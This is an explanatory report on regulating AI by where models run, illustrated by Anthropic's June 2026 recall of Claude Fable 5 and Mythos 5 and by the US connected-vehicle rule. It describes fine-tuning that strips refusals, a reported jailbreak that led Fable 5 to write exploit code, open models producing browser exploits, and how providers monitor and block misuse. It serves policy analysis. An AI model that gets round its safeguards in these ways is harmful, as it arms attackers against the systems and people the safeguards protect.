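# Regulating AI by Deployment Architecture: Cloud-Hosted, Hybrid and Local Systems

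## Where AI models run, and what others can see, stop and check

Regulating AI by deployment architecture means making the duties attached to an AI system depend, at least partly, on whose machines run it. A company can keep a model on its own servers and offer it over the internet. It can also publish the model as a file for anyone to copy, build it into a phone, or install it inside a customer's sealed network. The model may give the same answer to the same question in each case, but different people can watch it work, fix it or switch it off.

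Lawmakers have mostly based AI rules on how capable a model is or what people use it for. In *Local AI Governance*, a review of research on AI that runs on private computers, Sokhansanj (2025) argued that such rules rest on an unspoken assumption that the machines are in data centres, where a regulator can find them. Whether this is still true depends on file sizes, memory and who owns the computers.

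### Weights and access

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set through a long and costly process called training. To run the model, a computer loads the weights into memory and combines them with numbers that represent the user's text, using billions of multiplications. Each pass through this calculation produces the next small piece of the answer. Anyone with the file and a large enough computer can run the model without the developer's involvement or knowledge.

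Someone who holds the file can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually on a far smaller set of examples, to change its behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. Someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing requests for attack code, which takes little money or effort and removes one of its safeguards (the training, filters and account rules meant to prevent harmful use). The damage can also be accidental. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report on models with downloadable weights, cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training and standard tests often missed the change.

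Most people use AI models without having a copy of the weights. They use an app, or software that connects to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and receive replies. The weights stay on the provider's servers, which receive text and send text back. Because every request passes through these servers, the provider can log, filter, charge for or refuse it.

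### Five arrangements

The most familiar arrangement is the developer's own service. For example, Anthropic trains Claude, and people use it through Anthropic's app or API. Cloud companies may also resell access. *Qwen 3.6 Open vs Opus 4.7 vs Gemma 4* notes that customers could also reach Claude Opus 4.7 through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry. Requests then pass through a second company's machines, but customers still don't get the model's weights.

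Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so a company that had no part in training the model can act as its host, running it on the company's own servers. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, used such hosts for some of the tests behind its *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026). It accessed Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 through Fireworks, and GLM-4.7 through Together. The Chinese developers that trained these models, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, do not handle requests sent to an outside host.

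A customer can also run a model inside its own closed network. A bank or defence ministry, for example, can install the weights on machines that have no connection to the public internet and are administered by its own staff. The weights may be open ones it downloaded or closed ones the developer supplied under contract.

A hybrid device, such as a phone or a car, runs a small model for simple requests and passes harder ones to a remote server. Even a device that does all the computing itself may rely on its maker for updates or for permission to start.

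A fully local system runs entirely on machines its user controls and needs no remote service. Some versions of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 are small enough to run this way, and *Kimi K2.6, Qwen, and Gemma 4* describes one that works on a phone in airplane mode. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from the phone itself in places without mobile coverage.

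### Open is not the same as local

Whether a developer has published a model's weights is a separate question from whose computer runs the model, though arguments about these systems tend to conflate the two. All four combinations exist. Claude Opus 4.7 is closed and remote, Kimi K2.5 on Fireworks is open and remote, and Gemma 4 on a phone in airplane mode is open and local. People forget the fourth combination, a closed model that runs locally. One example is Gemini Nano, which Google has built into phones since 2023 without releasing the weights for general use. Because the file is on the user's hardware, its secrecy depends on the device's security.

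The confusion would cause practical problems in a statute. A ban on publishing weights would not apply to Gemini Nano. A duty on commercial hosts to keep logs would cover Kimi K2.5 when Fireworks hosts it, but not when someone runs the identical file on their own server.

### Observable, revocable, auditable

An AI system is observable to a party, such as the developer, the host or a regulator, if that party can see it in use. Calling a system observable without naming the party is ambiguous, because parties differ in what they can see. A host can observe the service it runs, though it may choose to keep no records. A regulator normally sees only what the host hands over, and the developer of an open-weight model can't see how it is used on other people's servers.

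A system is revocable if someone can stop or change it after release. The useful measures are how quickly they can do so and for what share of the copies. When Anthropic withdrew two hosted models in June 2026, customers had no copies for it to recover. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models "come with no undo button", since people can copy the file and pass it on indefinitely. Licence terms are a poor substitute, since the same report cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

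The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to the news site The Decoder. But users get a model that no provider can alter or shut down and that sends no data back. A hospital that has built its record-keeping on a model might well count that as a safety feature.

A system is auditable if an outsider can check it, either by testing the model or by reading reliable records of its use. An open-weight model is easy to test because anyone can download and examine it, but when it runs on private machines, there may be no records that an outsider can read or trust. An outsider can test a closed hosted model only by querying its API, with no guarantee that the model will be the same tomorrow, but the host may hold a complete log of its use. Someone who can run and modify an open-weight model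 may still be unable to find out what it was trained on. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

### One flaw in five places

Suppose a researcher finds, a month after a model's release, that putting one odd sentence before a request stops the model from refusing. Anyone who knows the sentence can get working attack code, and by evening the sentence has spread widely online.

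A developer that runs its own service can search whatever logs it keeps, block the sentence for everybody within hours, suspend the accounts that used it and then retrain the model. Outsiders can confirm that the sentence no longer works, but they need access to the developer's logs to confirm how often it worked before.

If the model is open-weight and runs at outside hosts, the developer can do little more than write to the hosts. Each host decides whether to filter the sentence, and a customer who dislikes the filter can move to another host or download the weights. In a closed network, the customer's administrators decide whether to filter it. The developer may send a corrected version, but the customer has to test and approve it first, and nobody outside will know whether staff have used the sentence in the meantime.

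With a hybrid device, the maker can block the sentence on its servers at once, but the model on the device needs an update, which reaches only devices that go online and accept it. Outsiders can buy the device and test it. They may be able to check the server half through remote attestation, in which hardware provides cryptographic proof of which software a distant machine is running. For fully local systems, the developer can publish corrected weights and ask people to switch, but the people who most want to use the flaw will keep the old weights.

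| Arrangement | Who can see the flaw in use | Who can stop it, how fast, for what share of copies | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer, within hours, for all users | Present behaviour through the API; past use only if the developer shares logs |
| Open-weight model on another company's servers | The host | Each host, within hours, for its own customers only | The published weights; past use only if the host shares logs |
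| Customer's closed network | The customer's administrators | The customer, whenever it installs a fix; the developer only through the contract | Whatever the customer permits |
| Hybrid device | The maker, for requests that reach its servers | The maker, within hours on its servers and more slowly on devices that accept updates | The device's behaviour; the server's software if attestation exists |
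| Fully local system | The user | The user, one copy at a time | The published weights, if the model is open; nothing about use or altered copies |

Z.ai found a problem of this kind in August 2026, before it published the weights of GLM-5.3. The company announced the model on 14 August but, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3*, held back the weights because the model had become better than planned at finding security holes and Z.ai wanted to harden it first. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, after which it could no longer change every copy.

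### What fits on which machine

Not every model can use all five arrangements, because the weights have to fit in a machine's memory. The arithmetic is short:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 8 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 billion bytes of memory, or about 4 GB, which an ordinary laptop can spare. Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. A model with a trillion parameters at the same precision needs about 500 GB. Running a model takes somewhat more memory, because the machine must also store a working record of the conversation.

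Engineers can store a model's weights in fewer bits by rounding them, a step called quantization. Sokhansanj describes reductions from 32 or 16 bits to as few as 3, with some loss of quality that often does not matter for typical uses. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), a study of power use on consumer hardware, covers eighteen small models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, typically at 4 or 8 bits, because the researchers preferred models that needed no more than 8 GiB of memory.

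At the other end, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. By the formula, that is 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, has 32 GB, so it would take 44 of them to hold even the 4-bit version, with almost no room for anything else. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB, according to Cornelißen.

Some techniques let a small computer run a model that is too large for its fast memory. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their weights in each step, so a computer can keep that fraction in fast graphics memory and the rest in cheaper storage. *Kimi K2.6, Qwen, and Gemma 4* reports trillion-parameter models running in roughly this way on a Mac with 96 GB of memory. By the formula, most of a 500 GB file must then stay in slower storage, which is tolerable for a hobbyist but impractical for serving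 a thousand customers.

The largest open-weight models usually run on servers, so a regulator could find the host. The host need not be a separate company. Moonshot AI's page includes the commands for serving the model, and an organisation with enough hardware can host it itself. Open-weight models also vary too much in size to be regulated as a single class. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish weights, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times the size of others.

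### How far behind the best closed models

Downloadable models are months behind the best hosted ones. Most of this would matter little if they were years behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177. Epoch AI, using its own index, had found an average lag of four months since January 2026, roughly the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

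In cybersecurity the lag looks longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A model half a year behind can still do damage. In an October 2026 test summarised on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working one-click exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

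How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on seventeen benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Some of the apparent catching up may therefore come from practice on known questions. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would also make the lag longer. Three to seven months is a fair working estimate of the lag behind the best closed models on sale, and there is good reason to favour the upper end.

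Those figures describe models that mostly need servers. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025), Somala and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that run on a single gaming card costing under $2,500. They warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. Epoch AI's list of its work on open models includes no later estimate for consumer hardware.

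Newer evidence is piecemeal, but it all shows fast improvement. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open-weight model that would run on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, with no increase in the laptop's memory. *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now* (2026) describes one person's small test, in which laptop models went from failing every attempt at a coding task to passing 90% within four months. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that local models equalled or beat the leading ones on 71.3% of queries, up from 23.2% in 2023. These queries were single questions about everyday chat and reasoning, which favour small models. Sokhansanj described local models as trailing in highly complex reasoning, novel code and very long documents.

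### Three triggers for a rule

Every rule needs a trigger, a fact about a system that brings a duty into force. A capability trigger depends on what the model can do, or on a proxy for it. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An application trigger depends on how the system is used. The same Act classes software that sorts job applicants as high-risk, however small the model. An architecture trigger depends on whose machines run the model and what connections those machines keep. A law with this trigger might require anyone who serves a model over a network to be able to cut off a user within an hour. It might also require outside tests before a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer cannot cut off users after publication.

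A pure capability rule treats Kimi K3.1 Pro the same whether it runs on Moonshot's servers, an American host's servers or a bank's own servers. The rule on hiring software applies only when an employer uses the model to sort applicants. An architecture rule would give Moonshot, the host and the bank different duties for the same model.

In practice, legislators mix the triggers, sometimes without saying so. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models advises the same core safety measures for open and closed weights. Its drafters also acknowledged that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and they encourage developers of these models to build in safeguards before release, document the model clearly and warn the people who will build on it.

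## The withdrawal of two hosted Anthropic models in June 2026

A model on its developer's own servers should be the easiest kind to recall. In June 2026, a US government order about foreign users led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide for nearly three weeks. The recall worked, but it also cut off many people the order did not target, and it depended on a reading of export law that no court has tested.

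### From launch to return

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for general use, but a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests that touched on certain topics, including cybersecurity. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies through a programme called Project Glasswing.

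At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same evening that both models were going offline for all customers. The company's other models remained available.

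Access came back in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable until after 30 June, when Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models. Its users regained access on 1 July.

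### A disputed jailbreak

The order followed a report of a jailbreak, a prompting method that bypasses a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify several software security holes. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the hole.

The government's account of what happened next came mostly from officials speaking to reporters. One told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, according to law professor Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch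 for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks also wrote that the administration wanted the fault fixed and Fable back on general release "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026).

Anthropic replied that the letter had given no details of the security concern, and that officials had described only one narrow jailbreak, and only orally. The company then ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks, so recalling models over findings like this one "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

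Anthropic was testing its own product and had a great deal of money at stake, but Lutnick's first letter contained no technical findings to weigh against its results. If Anthropic's results are right, the order took from paying customers a capability that anyone could still get by downloading Kimi, a family of open-weight models. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked in a letter on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether open-weight models that remained in public use had the same capability.

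The government's worry was still reasonable, because only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos, and even a harmless bypass was evidence about how strong those safeguards were. Anthropic replied that testers, including the US government and the UK's AISI, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

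While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that scans requests and replies and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, tried both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Because the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers, every Fable user got it as soon as access returned.

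It is hard to say how much the classifier contributed to the order's end, because Anthropic also made promises. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists these as detecting and fixing security risks, helping to develop standards for future models and reporting malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's own list includes giving government testers early access to its strongest models and their safeguards. When Mythos 5 returned, Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns.

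The two sides also had no shared way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily people can find it. It does not score how quickly the developer can fix the vulnerability, although hosted and downloaded models differ most in this respect.

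### Why an order about foreigners reached everyone

A host can see which account sent a request, what the request said and roughly where the sender's computer is. Location would have helped somewhat if the order had covered only people abroad, but the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States.

The legal definition made sorting users even harder. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, explains that the rules exempt lawful permanent residents as well as citizens. A French engineer in Seattle with a green card could therefore have used Fable 5, while a French colleague on a temporary work visa could not. Anthropic could not have determined which of them was exempt even from their passports.

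Many requests also reach Anthropic through other companies' software. A firm that builds a legal research tool on Claude sends its customers' questions through its own account, so Anthropic may know nothing about the person typing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that they might need controls on internal tools, autonomous agents and other systems that pass data to a restricted model.

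The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". With a month's notice, it could perhaps have collected documents or made business customers vouch for their staff. But it had only one evening, so it could either guess users' nationalities and risk penalties for being wrong, or shut everything down.

The letter of 26 June used a much more practical test. It allowed access for named organisations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic knows which organisation holds an account, so it could apply that test straight away. Hosting lets a company enforce rules about facts it records, such as account names and the text of requests, but it does not make it easier to enforce rules that depend on information the company has never collected.

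### Thirty days of records

Anthropic was better placed to see how people used the models. From launch day, it kept all prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offered the models, under a policy described in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. The change affected organisations with "zero data retention" agreements, whose prompts and outputs Anthropic had not been storing. Consumers saw no difference, because Anthropic already kept their data.

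Providers keep records because misuse may not show in any single request. Asking a model to check one piece of code for flaws is ordinary work, but two hundred such requests from nine accounts, all about software that one hospital uses, would look like preparation for an attack. A monitoring system that discards each request after examining it would miss the pattern. Some attackers also use stolen customer logins, as Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* points out, and their traffic stands out only when compared with the customer's normal behaviour. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic named the retained data as part of its defence against jailbreaks.

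Many banks, hospitals and law firms found the policy difficult to accept. Some had rules about who may see privileged or medical material, and letting another company hold client data meant notifying clients and rewriting contracts. In September Anthropic announced an alternative in which customers store the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the records for signs of serious misuse and sends warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee needs to look at the records. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

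This changes who can observe the system, though the model still runs in the same place. A warning helps a bank whose login has been stolen by a criminal, but if the customer's own management is misusing the model, the warning may go to the people responsible. Some protection remains, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* page says that live filters and account enforcement still apply to all traffic, even for customers with zero retention. But a law based on the assumption that every host of a powerful model holds a reviewable history of its use would already be wrong about some of Anthropic's largest customers.

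### Is a prompt an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which restrict the goods, software and technical information that American companies may send abroad. The letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. It had never before used one to keep a product from all foreigners.

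According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule for cases where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, which is a strange basis for a ban that applied equally to civilians in Canada.

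Both grounds also require an export or a similar transfer, and it is doubtful that one occurred. For users abroad, the letter referred to "sending or taking" the model out of the country, but a hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers. For foreigners inside the United States, the letter relied on the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, if a company in California shows controlled chip designs to a visiting engineer from China, the law treats this as an export to China, although nothing has crossed a border. The rule applies when the company "releases" technology or source code to the foreign national, so Commerce's argument for these users holds only if chatting with Fable 5 counts as a release of the model.

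Earlier BIS guidance supports the opposite conclusion. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that customers' use of software over the internet is not an export unless the provider also transfers technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. A Fable user receives answers and never sees the weights, design or code.

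Commerce's best reply may be distillation, in which someone puts many questions to a model and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities abroad, giving access to the model starts to resemble slowly transferring it. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code, which computers run, to the source code that people wrote, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. If the possibility of such laborious extraction does not bring object code under the rule, it is hard to see why it should bring a chatbot under it.

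Rozenshtein considers another theory, that the answers are the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a working plan for a cyberattack might qualify, and the user plainly receives it. But this theory supports banning only dangerous answers, and most people were asking Fable 5 for other things. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, which the company disputed. The letter contained no such argument. It named the two models but, as Mayer Brown observes, never identified the controlled items for which they were supposedly necessary.

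Congress also seems to have thought that BIS lacked this power. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. The bill would have had little purpose if the existing rules already covered such use.

The better reading of the existing rules is that ordinary use of a hosted model is not an export, but no judge has had to decide the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. Commerce has not given up its contrary position either. In the letter ending the controls, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable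 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), it said a licence is "no longer required" for exports of the models, including deemed exports, which leaves it able to take the same position again.

### A blunt recall

The recall did about as well as any recall could in speed and share of copies removed. Both models were unavailable within hours, and only the outputs people had already obtained during Fable's three days on sale remained, such as finished code or lists of security holes.

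Anthropic could also have taken much narrower measures. Its servers already sent some requests to Opus 4.8, so it could have sent all security-related requests there while it worked on the filter. It could also have kept Fable 5 running only for organisations it had vetted. The repair it eventually made was narrower than either. The licence requirement called for none of these measures and depended only on who was using the model. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) attributes this to the lack of a standard process for assessing such risks and of proportionate remedies once someone finds a problem. That seems right, because hosting made a range of remedies possible, but the government used a law that offers very few.

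The decision was also private, and the public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. At a congressional hearing in July, reported by S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said that it did not need their review. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were CAISI's job.

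Some secrecy is defensible, since publishing the details of an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers. But that does not explain why nobody outside the government knew what would end the order or who would decide. House members asked about both in their letter, among other questions. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute. Kessler seemed content with the existing arrangement, telling the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing process in the president's June executive order.

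Customers had no warning. In its complaint, quoted by MLex in *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform". That is a strong claim about a model that had been on the market for three days, especially as Opus 4.8 was still available as a substitute. For most companies, the burden was probably the work of switching. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every tool that called the two models, reroute it, and check the replacement against their own policies, promises to customers and industry rules. Products that automatically adopt the newest model could fail even if nobody had chosen to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that companies had been building on for a year would do far more damage.

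The order also took a defensive tool away from people repairing software. Mythos had found 23,019 issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ. The think tank CEPA argued that an order meant to prevent cyberattacks had hurt the defenders. Lutnick's second letter suggests that the government saw the problem, since critical-infrastructure organisations were among the first to regain access, but they had already been without Mythos 5 for two weeks.

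Anthropic's foreign staff lost access too, possibly including people it needed to fix the fault. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says that such a ban locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70% of the technical staff were born abroad. The claim overstates the effect, since many of those engineers will be citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

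In the same article, Graylin and Rosenwasser describe two competitors' releases as responses to the order. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as a model that any business could download and run on its own hardware. The Japanese company Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Z.ai cannot have trained a model overnight, so at most the timing and the sales pitch were a response. But the pitch had an obvious audience, because buyers who fear being cut off will accept a somewhat worse product from elsewhere. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* says American export controls have run into this risk before.

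Europeans disagreed about whether Washington had used the order as a weapon against its allies. The law professor Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea of a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe and thinks the order may have reflected a genuine security concern, or a disproportionate reaction to one. The motive may not matter much to a company deciding where to run its software. Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers around the world in a post to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

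## The US rule on connected vehicles

The buyers who turned away from Anthropic in June 2026 feared that someone in another country could switch off a product they relied on. The US Commerce Department had acted on a similar fear about cars in January 2025, when it restricted those whose wireless equipment or self-driving software comes from companies tied to China or Russia. The rule is close to an architecture rule because it doesn't cover cars with no wireless link, but in most cases the outcome depends on who supplied the car or its software.

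### The legal power

The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). During a declared national emergency, this law lets the president restrict dealings in any property in which a foreign person has an interest. A 2019 executive order declared an emergency over foreign technology and delegated this power to the commerce secretary.

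Commerce can ban a whole class of transactions if they meet two conditions. First, the technology must come from a person or company that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls, directs or has jurisdiction over. Second, the transactions must pose an undue risk of sabotage of American technology, an undue risk of catastrophe for critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or an unacceptable risk to national security or public safety. When BIS published the car rule, the listed adversaries were China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The rule names only China and Russia, because BIS judged that only those two had both the laws and the car industries to pose the threat.

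BIS also issued the order to Anthropic, but under export law. It made the car rule far more openly, holding two rounds of public comment, which drew 57 and then 101 submissions, and revising the text in response. Under the car rule, BIS can still send a company an "is informed" notice, as it did to Anthropic. But a carmaker can request a formal opinion on a planned deal, and BIS must respond within 60 days. The carmaker can also appeal if BIS refuses permission.

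The president can't use IEEPA to regulate "information or informational materials", such as films, publications and news feeds. BIS reads this exemption as covering only expressive works, not a car's location reports or diagnostic data.

### What the rule covers

The rule defines a connected vehicle as one made mainly for public roads that communicates wirelessly with any other network or device. Bluetooth is enough, so nearly every new car qualifies. Motorcycles count too, but trains, electric bicycles and vehicles rated above 10,000 pounds do not.

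BIS considered regulating six systems inside the car, including battery management and driver assistance, and chose two. One of these, the vehicle connectivity system, is the hardware and software that directly enable radio communication above 450 megahertz, such as cellular modems, Wi-Fi modules and external antennas. The rule exempts sensors and parts that only receive signals, such as satellite navigation. Several commenters wanted BIS to include lidar, which maps a car's surroundings with lasers and often comes from China. BIS agreed that lidar posed a security risk but chose to regulate the equipment that sends sensor data out of the car.

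The other system the rule covers is the automated driving system, which can do all of the driving for a sustained period (Levels 3 to 5 on the industry's six-level scale). Cruise control and lane-keeping fall below Level 3. BIS regulates only the software in automated driving systems, because the supporting hardware varies widely between carmakers and rarely has its own connection.

### Who counts as Chinese or Russian

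The ownership test also covers companies based outside the two countries if people or firms subject to Chinese or Russian jurisdiction can decide their important matters, whether through shares, board seats, contracts or informal agreements. BIS gives examples of companies that fail the test. In one, a Chinese government fund holds only 1% of a company, but its special share carries a veto over mergers and major changes of strategy. In another, three of a company's eight directors are Chinese citizens, and big decisions need a 75% majority, so the three can block them.

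An American carmaker does not violate the rule merely by owning a Chinese subsidiary, but the rule prohibits any covered software that the subsidiary writes. A single Chinese component is enough for an entire self-driving software suite to count as Chinese. BIS set no minimum amount because it feared that companies would pad their programs with harmless code to stay below it.

Under the rule, an employee's citizenship alone does not make a product Chinese or Russian. A Chinese engineer on a work visa can write connectivity software for an American carmaker, whereas the June 2026 order would have barred that engineer from using Fable 5. Companies follow the car rule by checking their suppliers and owners, which they can do from contracts, without the nationality checks that Anthropic could not carry out in one evening.

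### Dates, declarations and records

Starting with model year 2027, companies may not import or sell connected cars that contain covered software from Chinese or Russian suppliers. Carmakers tied to either country may not sell new connected cars, even if all the software comes from elsewhere, and they may not run driverless taxi services. The ban on importing connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts that have no model year.

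Carmakers and hardware importers must file declarations of conformity each year, certifying that they have checked their supply chains and found no prohibited supplier. They can rely on written statements from suppliers. They must keep the underlying business records, such as contracts, invoices and import papers, for ten years.

BIS originally proposed that companies submit full lists of components and a list of the external addresses that the car's hardware connects to. After complaints about trade secrets and paperwork, BIS let companies keep the component evidence themselves and produce it on request, and it removed the list of addresses from the declaration. An inspector can therefore establish who wrote a modem's software but may learn nothing about where the modem sends its data, even though the rule is meant to address that danger.

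Some transactions can go ahead despite the bans. A general authorization covers a category of low-risk cases, and companies can use it without notifying BIS. In the draft rule, BIS suggested categories such as manufacturers that make fewer than 1,000 vehicles, cars on public roads for fewer than 30 days a year, and cars used only for display or research. Under the final rule, BIS is to publish the categories separately. Companies that don't qualify need a specific authorization, which BIS grants case by case and can make conditional on outside audits, security standards or changes to how a company is run.

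### Open source, firmware and older code

Firmware, the software built into a device to control it, is exempt. BIS accepted that firmware carries similar risks, but it usually comes installed in the hardware, so banning it would have effectively banned the hardware years before the hardware deadline.

Open-source software is exempt if anyone can obtain, study, change and share all of its source code. BIS declined to exclude projects with Chinese contributors, relying on public scrutiny to expose sabotage. It added the words "in its entirety" with AI in mind. A language model or other neural network does not qualify if its developer calls it open source but withholds some of the source code or training data. Very few well-known models would qualify, because BIS expects the training data itself to be available, and the releases Mozilla examined lacked even a full description of it.

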